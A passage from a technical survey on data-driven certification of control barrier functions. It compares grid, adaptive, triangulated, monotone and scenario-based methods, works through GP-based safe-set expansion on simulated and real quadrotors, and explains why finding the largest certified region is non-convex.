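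If the slack is zero anywhere in the region, a test with a positive margin fails however fine the grid is. The slack is exactly zero on the cart's braking curve, where full braking only just keeps h₊ from falling. The cart's unit disc fails at x = ±1, v = 0, where ḣ is zero whatever the control. Lipschitz margins can therefore certify only regions where the controller can keep the slack positive at every boundary point, and the viability kernel is usually not such a region.

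### Denser sampling where the slack is thin

A uniform grid must be fine enough for the worst state in the region, which makes it too fine everywhere else. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the slack at each point separately. A point with slack q(x) certifies every state within a distance of

q(x)/(L_ḣ + γL_h),

for the same reason as in the lemma. The computer then needs only enough points for these balls to cover the region.

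In the tank example, checking the point x = 0 certifies everything within 0.24 of it, while checking a point near |x| = 0.9 certifies only what is within about 0.045. Thirteen well-placed points cover the region, whereas a uniform grid with the same constants needs 22. In the simulated quadrotor of Wang and colleagues, the samples were likewise much denser near the boundary than in the middle. They were also denser for downward than for upward speeds, possibly because the propellers could not produce reverse thrust.

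Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, work out a similar rule for systems that move in steps from x to a next state x⁺. They want to prove h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − ᾱ)h(x) at every state. At the sampled states they test a stricter inequality,

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) + δ, with α < ᾱ and δ > 0.

The difference between the two inequalities has to cover the gaps between samples. It does so if every state has a sample within the distance

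ε = (δ + (ᾱ − α)h)/(L_h(L_f + 1 − ᾱ)),

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the chosen controller. This distance grows with h, so the authors divide the region into layers by the value of h and sample the deeper layers more sparsely.

The example is a simulated oscillator with two state variables, whose state must stay between circles of radius 0.4 and 2.8. With α = 0.2, ᾱ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the permitted distance is about 0.003 at the boundary and about 0.06 in the deepest part of the region.

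| ᾱ | Samples without layers | Number of layers | Samples with layers | Time with layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

Layers reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 18. A larger ᾱ also requires fewer samples, but the guarantee is weaker because h may fall faster inside the region, which is still invariant. The running time rises with the number of layers because the program draws points from a larger set and discards those outside the layer.

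The certificate depends on the constant L_f, which Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate by comparing many pairs of sampled states and taking the steepest change they find. The true constant is at least as large as this estimate. If it is larger, the permitted distances are too large and the proof has gaps.

### The cost of dimension

A grid with 100 values per axis has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At a million tests per second, checking the two-dimensional grid takes a hundredth of a second, while the six-dimensional grid takes almost twelve days. The quadrotor model of Wang and colleagues has nine state variables, for position, velocity and orientation. A grid over all nine, also with 100 values per axis, would have 10¹⁸ points and take more than 30,000 years to check.

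These figures are too low if the distance to the nearest grid point must stay the same. The centre of a grid cell is further from its corners in higher dimensions, so Mulagaleti and Del Prete give the permitted spacing as 2ε/√n for n state variables. If 100 values per axis are enough for a given distance in two dimensions, six dimensions require 174 per axis, or about 2.8 × 10¹³ points in total.

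The GP multiplier k also has to grow with the number of grid points. If the engineer divides a failure probability of 4.5% equally among them, k is 4.6 for 10⁴ points and 7.5 for 10¹².

Adaptive sampling reduces the number of samples needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Mulagaleti and Del Prete derive a version of their certificate for random samples, and the number it requires grows exponentially too.

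### Functions that are affine on triangles

The grid lemma assumes that only the steepest slope of h is known, but an engineer who chooses a simple shape for h can use that shape too. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) divides the allowed set into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, whose corners are the sampled states. On each triangle h is affine, meaning that its graph is flat, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere on the triangle.

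Their method also works in steps and needs no model. For each corner xⱼ, the engineer observes the next state xⱼ⁺ under one or more inputs. In each triangle, h then has to satisfy

h(xⱼ⁺) > λh(xⱼ) + bLc

at every corner. Here b is the steepest slope of h, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, c is the largest distance between two corners, and λ ≥ 0 is a number that the program may choose separately for each triangle.

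To see why this is enough, take a state x inside a triangle. It is a weighted average of the corners, and because h is affine there, h(x) is the same weighted average of the values of h at the corners. If the controller applies the same average of the corner inputs, the next state x⁺ lies within Lc of each xⱼ⁺ (c includes any differences in the inputs). Then h(x⁺) is at most bLc below the weighted average of the values h(xⱼ⁺), so h(x⁺) ≥ λh(x), and x⁺ is in the region whenever x is.

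The result is deterministic, so it holds for every state and has no confidence level. It requires a valid upper bound on L and noise-free observations. The region must also contract at its boundary. A corner with h = 0 has to move at least Lc into the region in one step, which again rules out regions where the best control only just succeeds.

All the examples have two state variables:

- For a linear system without inputs, 441 observed transitions were enough to find a region close to the largest invariant one.
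- For a nonlinear system without inputs, Strong and colleagues used 10,201 transitions on a grid with spacing 0.02. The region was larger than the best disc obtained from a simple Lyapunov function. With L = 4.05, a corner on the boundary had to move about 0.11 inwards, in an allowed set only 2 wide.
- For a linear system with one input, they tried 21 inputs at each of 441 states. The area of the region approached that of the largest control invariant set.

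They also tried adding samples where the program needed them, mostly near the boundary. On the first linear system this took 453 transitions, no fewer than the uniform grid needed. Strong and colleagues note that the standard triangulation becomes computationally difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent methods can handle up to 17.

For a machine that must stay safe while it learns, where the data come from matters even more than how many there are. Wang and colleagues check each grid point by evaluating the GP there, and the drone flies only to selected grid points inside the current certified region to take new measurements. Strong and colleagues use a real observation at every corner of their grids, which cover the whole allowed set, including states outside the final region. An engineer can collect such data from a simulator, but a real machine may be unable to recover from some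 of those states.

### Knowing more about the system

The exponential number of points comes from assuming little more than a Lipschitz constant. If the engineer knows that the dynamics are linear, for example, a few measurements determine them everywhere. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains that n + m noise-free steps along a single trajectory can be enough for a system with n state variables and m inputs, if the inputs vary enough. For the cart, that would be three steps.

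Monotonicity is a weaker assumption that also covers many nonlinear systems. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any component of the next state. A common model of freeway traffic is monotone because more cars in one section never lead to fewer cars later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property for systems in which high values are the dangerous ones, and chooses an h that never rises when a state variable rises.

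A whole box of states can then be checked from two of its corners. If h is at least zero at the lowest corner, it must also be at least zero at the state that follows the highest corner. Every other state in the box leads to a next state that is no higher, and therefore at least as safe. The argument uses no Lipschitz constant, and the box can be large.

On a predator–prey model with two variables, Alavi and colleagues needed 9 simulator queries, while a Lipschitz method needed a million. With 100 variables they needed 107 queries and about ten seconds. Their largest example, a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, took 13,666 queries and 13 minutes. They prove that the number of queries grows linearly with the number of variables if the number of boxes stays fixed as variables are added. The search may still end without a certificate.

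The assumption about danger is restrictive. The cart is monotone, because more speed or acceleration never leads to a lower position or speed. With only the right-hand wall, high positions are dangerous and the method applies. Adding the left-hand wall makes low positions dangerous too, so the method no longer applies.

### Random samples and what they certify

In scenario optimisation, the engineer draws states at random, imposes the barrier condition only at those states, and then bounds how much of the state space can violate it. This requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor a special structure. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to systems that the engineer can observe but has no equations for.

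They write h as a polynomial with m unknown coefficients. For each of N random states they observe the next state under several inputs. A linear program then looks for coefficients that satisfy the barrier condition at all the samples while making h large on average, as a substitute for maximising the region's volume. If

N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + m + 1),

then with confidence at least 1 − β, at most a fraction α of the allowed set violates the condition. If the certified region fills a fraction P of the allowed set, at least 1 − α/P of its states have an input that keeps the system inside at the next step. This kind of guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC): "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the permitted violations.

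Raising the confidence requires few extra samples because β appears inside a logarithm. Wu and colleagues set β = 10⁻²⁰. With α = 0.01 and 91 coefficients, the formula gives N = 27,611. N does not depend directly on the number of state variables, and the same N served for a polynomial of degree 12 in two variables and one of degree 2 in twelve. In the twelve-dimensional case, the region filled 79% of the allowed set, at least 98.7% of its states could remain inside for one step, and the computation took 12 seconds. The number of variables still affects N through the choice of polynomial. A full polynomial of degree 4 in twelve variables has 1,820 coefficients and would need about 373,000 samples.

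A region is invariant only if every state in it has a successor in it. A one-step guarantee for most states is not enough, because it may not hold again at later steps. For example, a system on the interval from 0 to 1 that moves 0.01 to the right at each step keeps exactly 99% of the states inside after one step, yet every trajectory leaves within 101 steps. The bound applies to a state drawn uniformly at random, and a trajectory may lead directly to the small part of the region where the condition fails.

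This problem occurs in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. For a two-variable oscillator, they estimated by simulation that the largest invariant region fills about 59% of the allowed set.

| α | Samples N | Share of the allowed set in the region | States guaranteed to stay for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 921 | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 2,762 | 62.3% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 5,523 | 56.3% | 91.1% |
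| 0.01 | 27,611 | 53.5% | 98.1% |

The regions in the first two rows are larger than the largest invariant region, so some of their states must eventually leave. For α = 0.1, these states make up at least 5% of the region. The region for α = 0.01 lies inside the largest invariant region, but the PAC guarantee alone does not prove this. Even if each step were an independent draw with a 98.1% chance of staying inside, the chance of staying inside for 100 steps would be about 15%.

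Wu and colleagues chose the weaker property because they consider full invariance too demanding for a system without a model. They suggest monitoring a running system by reapplying the guarantee at each step. This is useful as a warning, but the state a trajectory has reached is not a random draw, so the stated fraction is not its probability of staying safe.

Taking more samples reduces α but never brings it to zero. Samari and colleagues describe how a Lipschitz constant can rule out all violations if the slack at every sample exceeds the constant times the largest gap between samples. This again requires an exponential number of samples. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) likewise describes stronger guarantees as generally infeasible for a black-box system when such constants are unknown.

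A high probability of staying safe at each step is not enough to ensure long-term safety. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove this for a closed and bounded allowed set and random disturbances that can come arbitrarily close to any value in a known range. They show that some state has a positive chance of remaining safe forever only if the allowed set contains a region that is invariant under every disturbance in the range. Without such a region, the system has at least some fixed chance of leaving the allowed set during each sufficiently long period, so it is certain to leave eventually.

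The method therefore first uses the known dynamics to compute an invariant region. It uses random samples only to bound the probability that the system reaches that region safely within a fixed number of steps.

| Method | What the engineer must know | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid with Lipschitz margins | Lipschitz constants of h and ḣ, and valid bounds on d | Every state, for all time | 10⁴ model evaluations in two dimensions and 10¹² in six, at 100 values per axis |
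| Adaptive or layered sampling | Lipschitz constants and a model or valid bounds on it | Every state, for all time | 10 to 18 times fewer points in one two-dimensional example, but still exponential growth |
| Affine functions on triangles | A Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and noise-free observations | Every state, for all time | 441 to 10,201 observed transitions in two dimensions |
| Monotone certificates | That the system is monotone and only high values are dangerous | Every state, for all time | Linear growth in simulator queries if the number of boxes stays fixed |
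| Scenario optimisation | How to draw independent random states and observe what follows | A stated fraction of states, for one step, with a stated confidence | 27,611 sampled states for 91 coefficients and α = 0.01 |

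## The expansion cycle, worked through on a simulated quadrotor

An engineer who has intervals for the unknown term d, and a way to check a whole region against them, can start to enlarge that region. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and ran it on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The engineer supplies a first certified region C₀, a GP with a chosen kernel, a grid of states and a tolerance. Each round has five steps:

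1. Find the grid point in the current region where the GP's standard deviation σ is largest.
2. Compute a control û that would take the machine to that state.
3. Fly there, with the safety filter correcting û wherever it would break the robust barrier condition.
4. Measure d at that state and update the GP.
5. Search for the barrier function with the largest region that still meets the robust barrier condition under the new intervals.

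The algorithm stops when a round adds no more than the tolerance to the region's volume.

### What the steps assume

The first round cannot start without C₀, which the engineer has to find from the original model and a cautious bound on its error.

Step 1 does not require predicting the measurement's result, because σ depends only on the locations of earlier measurements. It is usually largest far from them, which often means near the edge of the region. Measuring there also narrows the intervals just outside, where the region has to grow. But in the earlier example, one measurement reduced the half-width one length scale away only from 0.75 to 0.61, so a region much wider than a length scale has to grow over many rounds. The rule can also waste flights, since the most uncertain state may lie where the barrier condition has ample slack. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics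 Learning* (2025) uses a looser rule and collects data wherever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The strongest assumption is in step 2, where Wang and colleagues assume that an engineer can always design a controller that drives the machine from its present state to the chosen one. Forward invariance does not imply this. For example, a chemical batch that has partly reacted cannot return to its earlier composition, even if every state along the way was safe. A drone's state includes its velocity, so the drone has to pass through the right height at the right speed and cannot simply go to the chosen state and wait.

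The safety filter makes some states harder to reach. Under the relaxed barrier condition, a machine that starts inside the region never reaches the boundary, so if the most uncertain state lies there, the machine can only take measurements near it. The filter may also cancel û completely and leave the machine stuck, as happened on a real robot described below.

Step 2 is easier for quadrotors than for most machines because quadrotors are differentially flat, which means that a smooth path for the drone's position and heading determines the tilt, thrust and rotation rates along it through the equations of motion. Planning a flight to the chosen state therefore means choosing a smooth curve. The controller subtracts the GP's mean prediction from the acceleration it commands. The curve may still require more thrust than the propellers can produce, or cross the boundary of the region, in which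 case the filter has to change it.

The algorithm also has no step for handling a barrier function that passes in one round and fails in the next. This can happen because a new measurement can move the GP's mean, so the new interval for d need not lie inside the old one. The stopping rule compares only the last two volumes, so it would end the search after a round in which the region shrank. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* avoids the problem by explicitly assuming that the safe set never shrinks.

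### Updating the GP in flight

Wang and colleagues give the simulated quadrotor six GPs, one for each component of acceleration and one for the rate of change of each angle. Each GP prediction uses the inverse matrix L = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹. Computing L from scratch for n measurements takes on the order of n³ operations, which is too slow for a drone that keeps collecting data.

Their recursive method stores L and changes only what is necessary. To remove some measurements, the program reorders the rows and columns so that these measurements come last, and then splits L into blocks:

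L = [A, B; Bᵀ, C].

The inverse for the remaining measurements is A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ. Computing it requires inverting only C, which has one row for each measurement removed. Adding measurements works similarly. With 300 measurements, a full inversion takes on the order of 300³, or 27 million, operations, while replacing one measurement takes on the order of 300², or 90,000.

In the simulation, the program kept 300 points, and prediction always took less than 20 milliseconds per step. At each step it added the most relevant new point and dropped the least relevant old one, using the kernel to measure how closely each was related to the current state. The predictions are exact given the 300 points it keeps, but the dropped points no longer contribute. This suits flight control, which needs accurate predictions only near the drone, but a certificate needs narrow intervals throughout the region, and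 the intervals widen again when the program drops points from places the drone has left.

Wang and colleagues tested the recursive method on a separate task, deliberately pushing the drone into unexplored states as it followed a set path. The GP correction greatly reduced the tracking error. The predictions also carried over to new places much better when the GPs used only velocity and orientation as inputs, without position. This makes sense because the simulated model errors came from a constant wind and a wrong mass, neither of which depends on position. In a room with a fan in one corner, the wind would depend on position, so GPs without that input could not predict where it makes flight dangerous.

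### A certificate with one free parameter

The task was to learn how fast a simulated drone could safely fly up and down inside an ellipsoid 0.8 metres wide and 1.2 metres high. The drone's true weight was 1.4 times its weight in the engineer's model, and an unknown constant wind of 0.1g acted on it, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The propellers could not push downwards, and their upward thrust could not exceed 1.8mg, where m is the drone's mass.

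Searching over all barrier functions is a non-convex problem, so Wang and colleagues fixed the shape of h in advance and left one number free:

h_μ = 1 − s²/0.36 − μv² − (x² + y²)/0.16 − (ẋ² + ẏ²)/0.25.

Here s is the height difference from the centre of the ellipsoid and v is the vertical speed, both positive downwards. The horizontal position is (x, y). The region is an ellipsoid in the six dimensions of position and velocity, and lowering μ stretches it only along the vertical speed axis.

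The certificate's μ fell from 6.3 at the start to 0.6 at the end. At the centre of the ellipsoid, a drone with no horizontal speed may move vertically at up to 1/√μ, so the limit rose from 0.40 to 1.29 metres per second. The volume of the region is also proportional to 1/√μ, so it grew by a factor of √(6.3/0.6), or about 3.2. The drone never left its certified region during learning.

### How close the drone came to its physical limit

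Wang and colleagues do not compare their result with the largest region possible for this shape, so a factor of 3.2 could be most of the possible growth or a small part of it. Their reported numbers are enough for an estimate.

Consider purely vertical motion. With a for the downward acceleration,

ḣ = −2v(s/0.36 + μa).

On the boundary h is zero, so the barrier condition requires ḣ ≥ 0. A sinking drone (v > 0) must therefore brake at a rate of at least s/(0.36μ). Since s is never more than 0.6, the braking that the certificate requires is at most

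0.6/(0.36μ) = 1.67/μ metres per second squared.

Inside the region, the term γh weakens the requirement. A drone that brakes exactly as hard as the boundary requires moves like a weight on a spring, as the cart did in its unit disc. One full trip down and up along the boundary takes 9.5 seconds with μ = 6.3 and 2.9 seconds with μ = 0.6.

The braking available depends on what m means in the thrust limit. Suppose that it is the modelled mass, and ignore the wind. Full thrust is then 1.8mg and acts on a true mass of 1.4m, so the net upward acceleration is

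1.8g/1.4 − g = 0.29g, or about 2.80 metres per second squared.

Setting this equal to 1.67/μ gives the smallest μ that the drone can support, about 0.595.

| Certificate | μ | Top vertical speed at the centre | Most braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of learning | 6.3 | 0.40 m/s | 0.03g |
| End of learning | 0.6 | 1.29 m/s | 0.28g |
| Limit for the true mass | 0.595 | 1.30 m/s | 0.29g |
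| Limit according to the uncorrected model | 0.21 | 2.17 m/s | 0.80g |

Under these assumptions, the algorithm found almost the entire region that this shape allows. The starting certificate used less than a tenth of the available braking. The last row shows that, without learning, an engineer who trusted the original model would have allowed speeds from which the real drone could not stop in time.

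The estimate is sensitive to both assumptions. If m is the true mass, the drone can brake at 0.8g, the limit is 0.21, and learning stopped far short of it. A horizontal wind of 0.1g hardly changes the limit, because the drone needs only a slight tilt to resist it. But if the wind blew straight down, the limit would be 0.91 and the reported value of 0.6 would not be safe.

The same calculation explains why the samples are denser at downward speeds. A sinking drone can slow down at only 0.29g, while a rising one can slow down at about 1g by cutting its propellers, so the slack is thinner at downward speeds. The lack of reverse thrust explains this less well, because reverse thrust would help only a rising drone to stop.

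### Gaps in the certificate

The error from a wrong mass does not quite fit the form d(x), because it depends on the thrust. If the model uses m and the true mass is 1.4m, the model overestimates the effect of thrust by 40%, which is an error of 0.40g at hover and 0.51g at full thrust. A GP that takes only the state as input cannot represent this dependence. If all its data came from near hover, it would predict an error of 0.40g during emergency braking too, and the engineer would count on 0.40g of braking when only 0.29g was available. A certificate with μ = 0.42 would then seem valid, although the drone could not stay inside its region. The final value of 0.6 avoided this mistake, but the method does not guarantee this.

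The grid lemma cannot certify this family of regions, for the same reason it fails on the cart's unit disc. Wherever the drone is at rest on the surface of the ellipsoid, the slack is zero for any thrust and any value of μ. The search may have avoided this problem because it tests only grid points inside the region.

Horizontal motion is also a problem, because a quadrotor must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and h_μ does not include the tilt angle. Suppose a level drone is drifting sideways at the boundary, at the central height and with no vertical speed. The barrier condition requires it to brake immediately, but no thrust or rotation rate can accelerate a level drone sideways at that instant. The certificate can therefore be valid only for nearly vertical flight, which is what the simulated task involved.

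The experiment shows that measurements can safely enlarge the certified region in one favourable simulation. The algorithm learned only one number in the certificate, and the engineers chose everything else about its shape.

### A real quadrotor with a growing safe set

The closest hardware test uses a different kind of certificate. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a Pelican quadrotor that learned an unknown vertical force in flight and recomputed its safe set several times. The method solves a differential equation on a grid to compute the set, as the standard method for viability kernels does. This was practical because the model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed. Another onboard controller kept the quadrotor stable sideways.

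The engineers placed the drone on a scale to measure how thrust depends on the motor command. They set the allowed heights, from the floor to 2.8 metres, and an initial error bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared. A Gaussian process modelled the remaining error as a function of height and speed, and the program used the model's 95% interval at each state separately.

After ten seconds of flight, the program fitted the GP and spent about two seconds computing a new safe set. This second set was too large, because ten seconds of data had left the GP's predicted intervals too narrow. The drone soon measured forces close to the edge of the predicted interval. A separate check detected the mismatch, and the safety controller repeatedly kept the drone from descending towards the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a third set, larger than the first but smaller than the second,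 and the check did not intervene again. The drone's path left the first set but stayed inside the final one throughout the flight, including before the program had computed it.

The check compares old predictions with new data. At the drone's current state, it calculates the probability that the force still lies in the interval used to compute the current safe set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over until the probability recovers. The paper proves only that, with at least the threshold probability, the safety controller does not make the drone less safe at that moment.

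In a test with a lighter drone, the engineers switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. The safety program had no information about the fan. With the check, the drone detected the disturbance and stayed away from the area, but without it the drone hit the ground several times. The safe set was fixed in this test, so the result concerns the check rather than the growth of the region. Wang and colleagues' algorithm has no such check, although its safety filter relies on the same kind of interval for each state.

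### Learned dynamics inside a fixed region

In *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested barrier certificates on a small robot that moves on two vibrating brushes. Its motion depends on the floor and the condition of the brushes, and the team had no model or simulator of it. The robot therefore learned its dynamics from scratch, along with a function that estimates how good each action is for reaching the centre of the test area.

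The team designed the certificates by hand. Four barrier functions, one for each side, kept the robot inside a square. Because the robot could only drive forwards, each function combined the distance to a side with a penalty for facing that side, which made the robot turn before reaching it. The team also simplified the learning problem by hand, for example by assuming that the robot's change in position depended on its heading and motor speeds but not on its current position.

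The robot explored at random for 1,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, or five minutes. It stayed in the square most of the time. Some barrier functions became negative, but the robot returned before the violations grew large. When the filter left it stuck, the program forced it to turn inwards, deliberately overriding the certificate. Afterwards, the learned controller brought it to the centre within 16 steps.

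The violations are consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the robot will return to the safe region after leaving it. Without an initial model, the robot has no certified region to start in. This may be acceptable for a slow robot on a flat floor, but a quadrotor that leaves its safe region may crash before it can recover. The square also stayed the same size, so the experiment tested learning under a certificate but not enlarging the certified region.

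In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram quadrotor around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network with no earlier training learned the unknown part of the dynamics during the flight, updating twice a second. The safety filter ran separately at 100 cycles per second, so slow learning did not delay control.

Pan and colleagues bound the network's error using conformal prediction instead of a GP's standard deviation. The program holds some data out of training, measures the network's errors on them, and chooses a bound that covers the required share of those errors, giving recent ones more weight because the wind may change. As the network improves, the bound shrinks and the filter interferes less. The bound holds with the required probability for one prediction at a time, so extending it to a whole flight raises the same difficulty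 as extending a GP interval from one state to all states.

The engineers supplied the barrier function, which measures the distance to the obstacles. Better predictions let the drone use more of a given region, but in Wang and colleagues' algorithm they also change the region.

### Learned barriers on real robots

Other hardware tests learn the barrier function and assume that the dynamics are known. Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2022), in *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions*, used a GP to represent h itself on a small Crazyflie quadrotor. They set

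h = m − 4σ²,

where m and σ are the GP's mean and standard deviation for a measured safety value. In unexplored places σ is large, so h is negative and the filter keeps the drone out.

The certified safe region at first contained only the drone's starting position. A person flew the drone with a joystick while it collected safety values at points at least 0.1 apart. The region expanded after 15 samples and again after 31. With more than 300 samples, it covered much of the space around two obstacles but not the obstacles themselves.

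The region grew on a real machine, but the drone learned only where the obstacles were, not how it moved. Even that information was partly artificial, because the program calculated the safety values from the obstacles' known positions and sizes and then added noise. The dynamics were those of the cart in three dimensions, with acceleration as the input. The safety theorem places no limit on this input, but with limited braking, a position can be clear of obstacles and still be unsafe at the drone's current speed, as in the cart example.

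A later test used a more realistic obstacle but did not expand the safe region during flight. In *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025), a Crazyflie avoided a chair whose surface a GP had learned from sensor data. The drone weighs 27 grams and can carry only 15 more, too little for a depth sensor, so the engineers built the barrier function before the flight.

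*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) also learns the barrier before deployment, training a neural network on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. With this barrier, wheeled robots avoided moving obstacles more safely and with less unnecessary caution than with existing methods. Yu and colleagues say they aim for better performance rather than a complete safety guarantee. Engineers can add recordings and retrain, but the method does not require the robot to stay inside a certified region while collecting them.

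## Why the largest certified region is hard to find

In the quadrotor simulation, enlarging the region meant lowering a single number, because the engineers had fixed the shape of h in advance. If h may be any function, the search in each round becomes a much harder problem:

maximise the volume of C over all functions h, subject to

max over u of (∂h/∂x)g(x)u + (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + m(x)) − k|∂h/∂x|σ(x) + γh(x) ≥ 0 at every state x in C.

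Wang and colleagues call the problem of finding the largest certified region non-convex, infinite-dimensional and intractable in practice. In a convex maximisation problem, the average of two permitted candidates is also permitted, and its score is at least the average of their scores. These properties guarantee that a candidate no small change can improve is the best overall, so a computer can start anywhere and keep making small improvements. The problem of maximising the region's volume has neither property, so it lacks this guarantee.

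### What goes wrong with averages

The first difficulty comes from the volume itself, because averaging two barrier functions can give a smaller region than either function gives alone. An ellipse centred at the origin is the region where h = 1 − xᵀMx is at least zero, and its area is π/√det M. The matrix diag(4, 0.25) gives an ellipse that reaches 0.5 along one axis and 2 along the other, and diag(0.25, 4) gives the same ellipse rotated by 90 degrees. Both have area π, about 3.14. The average of the two functions has the matrix diag(2.125, 2.125), which gives a disc of area π/2.125, about 1.48.

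The choice of control adds a second difficulty. Suppose an input with |u| ≤ 1 acts directly on one state variable, and let p be the slope of h in that variable. The best control contributes |p| to the barrier condition. If the other terms at some state add up to −1, the condition there is |p| ≥ 1. Both p = 1 and p = −1 satisfy it, since the controller can push in whichever direction raises h. Their midpoint, p = 0, fails because the input has no effect on h.

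The uncertainty penalty does not make the constraint non-convex by itself. It enters with a minus sign, which leads to conditions like kσ|p| ≤ 1, where any slope between two permitted slopes is also permitted. For the cart with a disturbance, the control and the penalty both act on the velocity and together contribute (1 − Δ)|p|. The constraint is therefore non-convex when Δ < 1, which is exactly when the brakes are sure to overcome the disturbance. It would be convex with Δ ≥ 1, but then no region can be certified.

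An engineer can remove the second difficulty by fixing the controller before the search. The maximum over u then disappears, and the condition at each state is convex in h. However, the resulting region is limited by what that controller can do.

The third difficulty is that the condition applies only inside C, and C depends on h. The system ẋ = x − x³, which has no control, shows the effect. It has stable rest points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Consider the functions

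h₁ = 0.81 − (x − 1)² and h₂ = (0.81 − (x + 1)²)/3.

The region of h₁ is the interval from 0.1 to 1.9, and the region of h₂ is the interval from −1.9 to −0.1. Both are invariant, because the system moves towards the rest point in the middle. The average of the two functions is

0.04 − (2/3)(x − 0.5)²,

whose region runs from about 0.26 to 0.74. It contains no rest point, and the system leaves it on the right.

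At x = 0.7, for instance, h₁ satisfies the condition. With γ = 1, h₂ violates it, but the condition does not apply to h₂ there because h₂ is negative. The condition does apply to the average, which violates it. Requiring the condition at every state from −2 to 2 would restore convexity, but it would also reject h₁, which violates the condition at x = −0.5 even though its region is valid.

### Too many functions and no cheap test

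A computer cannot search over all functions, so most methods restrict h to polynomials of some degree. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients for two state variables and 715 for the nine variables of the quadrotor model. A higher degree allows more shapes, but the number of coefficients grows quickly.

Even with h fixed, verifying the barrier condition requires checking that its left-hand side is never negative. For polynomials of degree four or more, this check is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as the number of variables grows. A sum-of-squares program replaces it with a stronger condition that a computer can check. The polynomial must equal zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials such as 1, x and xy, and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)², so it is never negative. Finding a suitable Q is a convex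 problem.

The sum-of-squares test rejects some polynomials that are never negative. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means proves that it is non-negative, but it is not a sum of squares. In a search for barrier functions, these rejections make the certified region smaller than necessary, but never unsafe.

### Trace in place of volume

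For most polynomials, the region's volume has no formula, so many searches optimise the trace of a coefficient matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) instead. Wang and colleagues, in their quadrotor paper, write h as 1 − zᵀμz, where μ is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and state that maximising the volume is equivalent to minimising the trace of μ. This is true if the engineer fixes the region's shape and changes only its scale, because the trace and the volume then both depend on one number.

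Minimising the trace of P does not always maximise the area of the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 1. The matrix diag(1, 1) has trace 2 and gives a disc of area 3.14. The matrix diag(2, 0.2) has a larger trace, 2.2, but gives an ellipse of area π/√0.4, or 4.97. Choosing the matrix with the smaller trace would therefore give a region more than a third smaller.

For an ellipse with half-axes a and b, the trace is 1/a² + 1/b², while the area is πab. The shorter axis dominates the trace, so minimising the trace favours round regions. The trace is still a reasonable guide to area, because the area is always at least 2π divided by the trace. However, a long, thin ellipse can have a large area even when its trace is large.

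### The alternating search

In their 2018 paper on polynomial systems, Wang and colleagues search for a region in which the system is safe and also converges to a rest point. They start from a given Lyapunov function V. For a system without control, they look for a polynomial h and two sum-of-squares polynomials L₁ and L₂ such that both

−(∂V/∂x)f − L₁h and (∂h/∂x)f + γh − L₂h

are sums of squares. The multipliers L₁ and L₂ handle the dependence of C on h. Inside the region L₂h is at least zero, so the second expression forces ḣ + γh to be at least zero too. Outside the region L₂h is negative or zero, so the requirement is weaker. The first expression does the same for the decrease of V.

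The price is that L₁h and L₂h are products of unknowns. If the system has a control, the controller u(x) is another unknown polynomial, and it appears multiplied by the gradients of V and h. V is given, so only the product with the gradient of h adds to the difficulty. Such a problem is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each unknown while the others stay fixed. The search uses this property by alternating:

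1. Find the largest sublevel set V ≤ c* in which V decreases, and start with h = c* − V.
2. Keep h fixed, and find the controller and multipliers that give the barrier condition the most slack.
3. Keep the controller and multipliers fixed, and find the h with the largest trace. Here the matrix Q comes from h = zᵀQz, so the sign is the reverse of the one in the quadrotor paper.
4. Return to step 2 unless the trace has stopped increasing.

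Steps 2 and 3 are convex problems. The search must start from a valid h, because step 2 has no solution for an invalid one. A Lyapunov function provides a valid starting h, since every Lyapunov region is also a barrier region. From then on, the previous h remains a candidate in step 3, so the trace cannot decrease.

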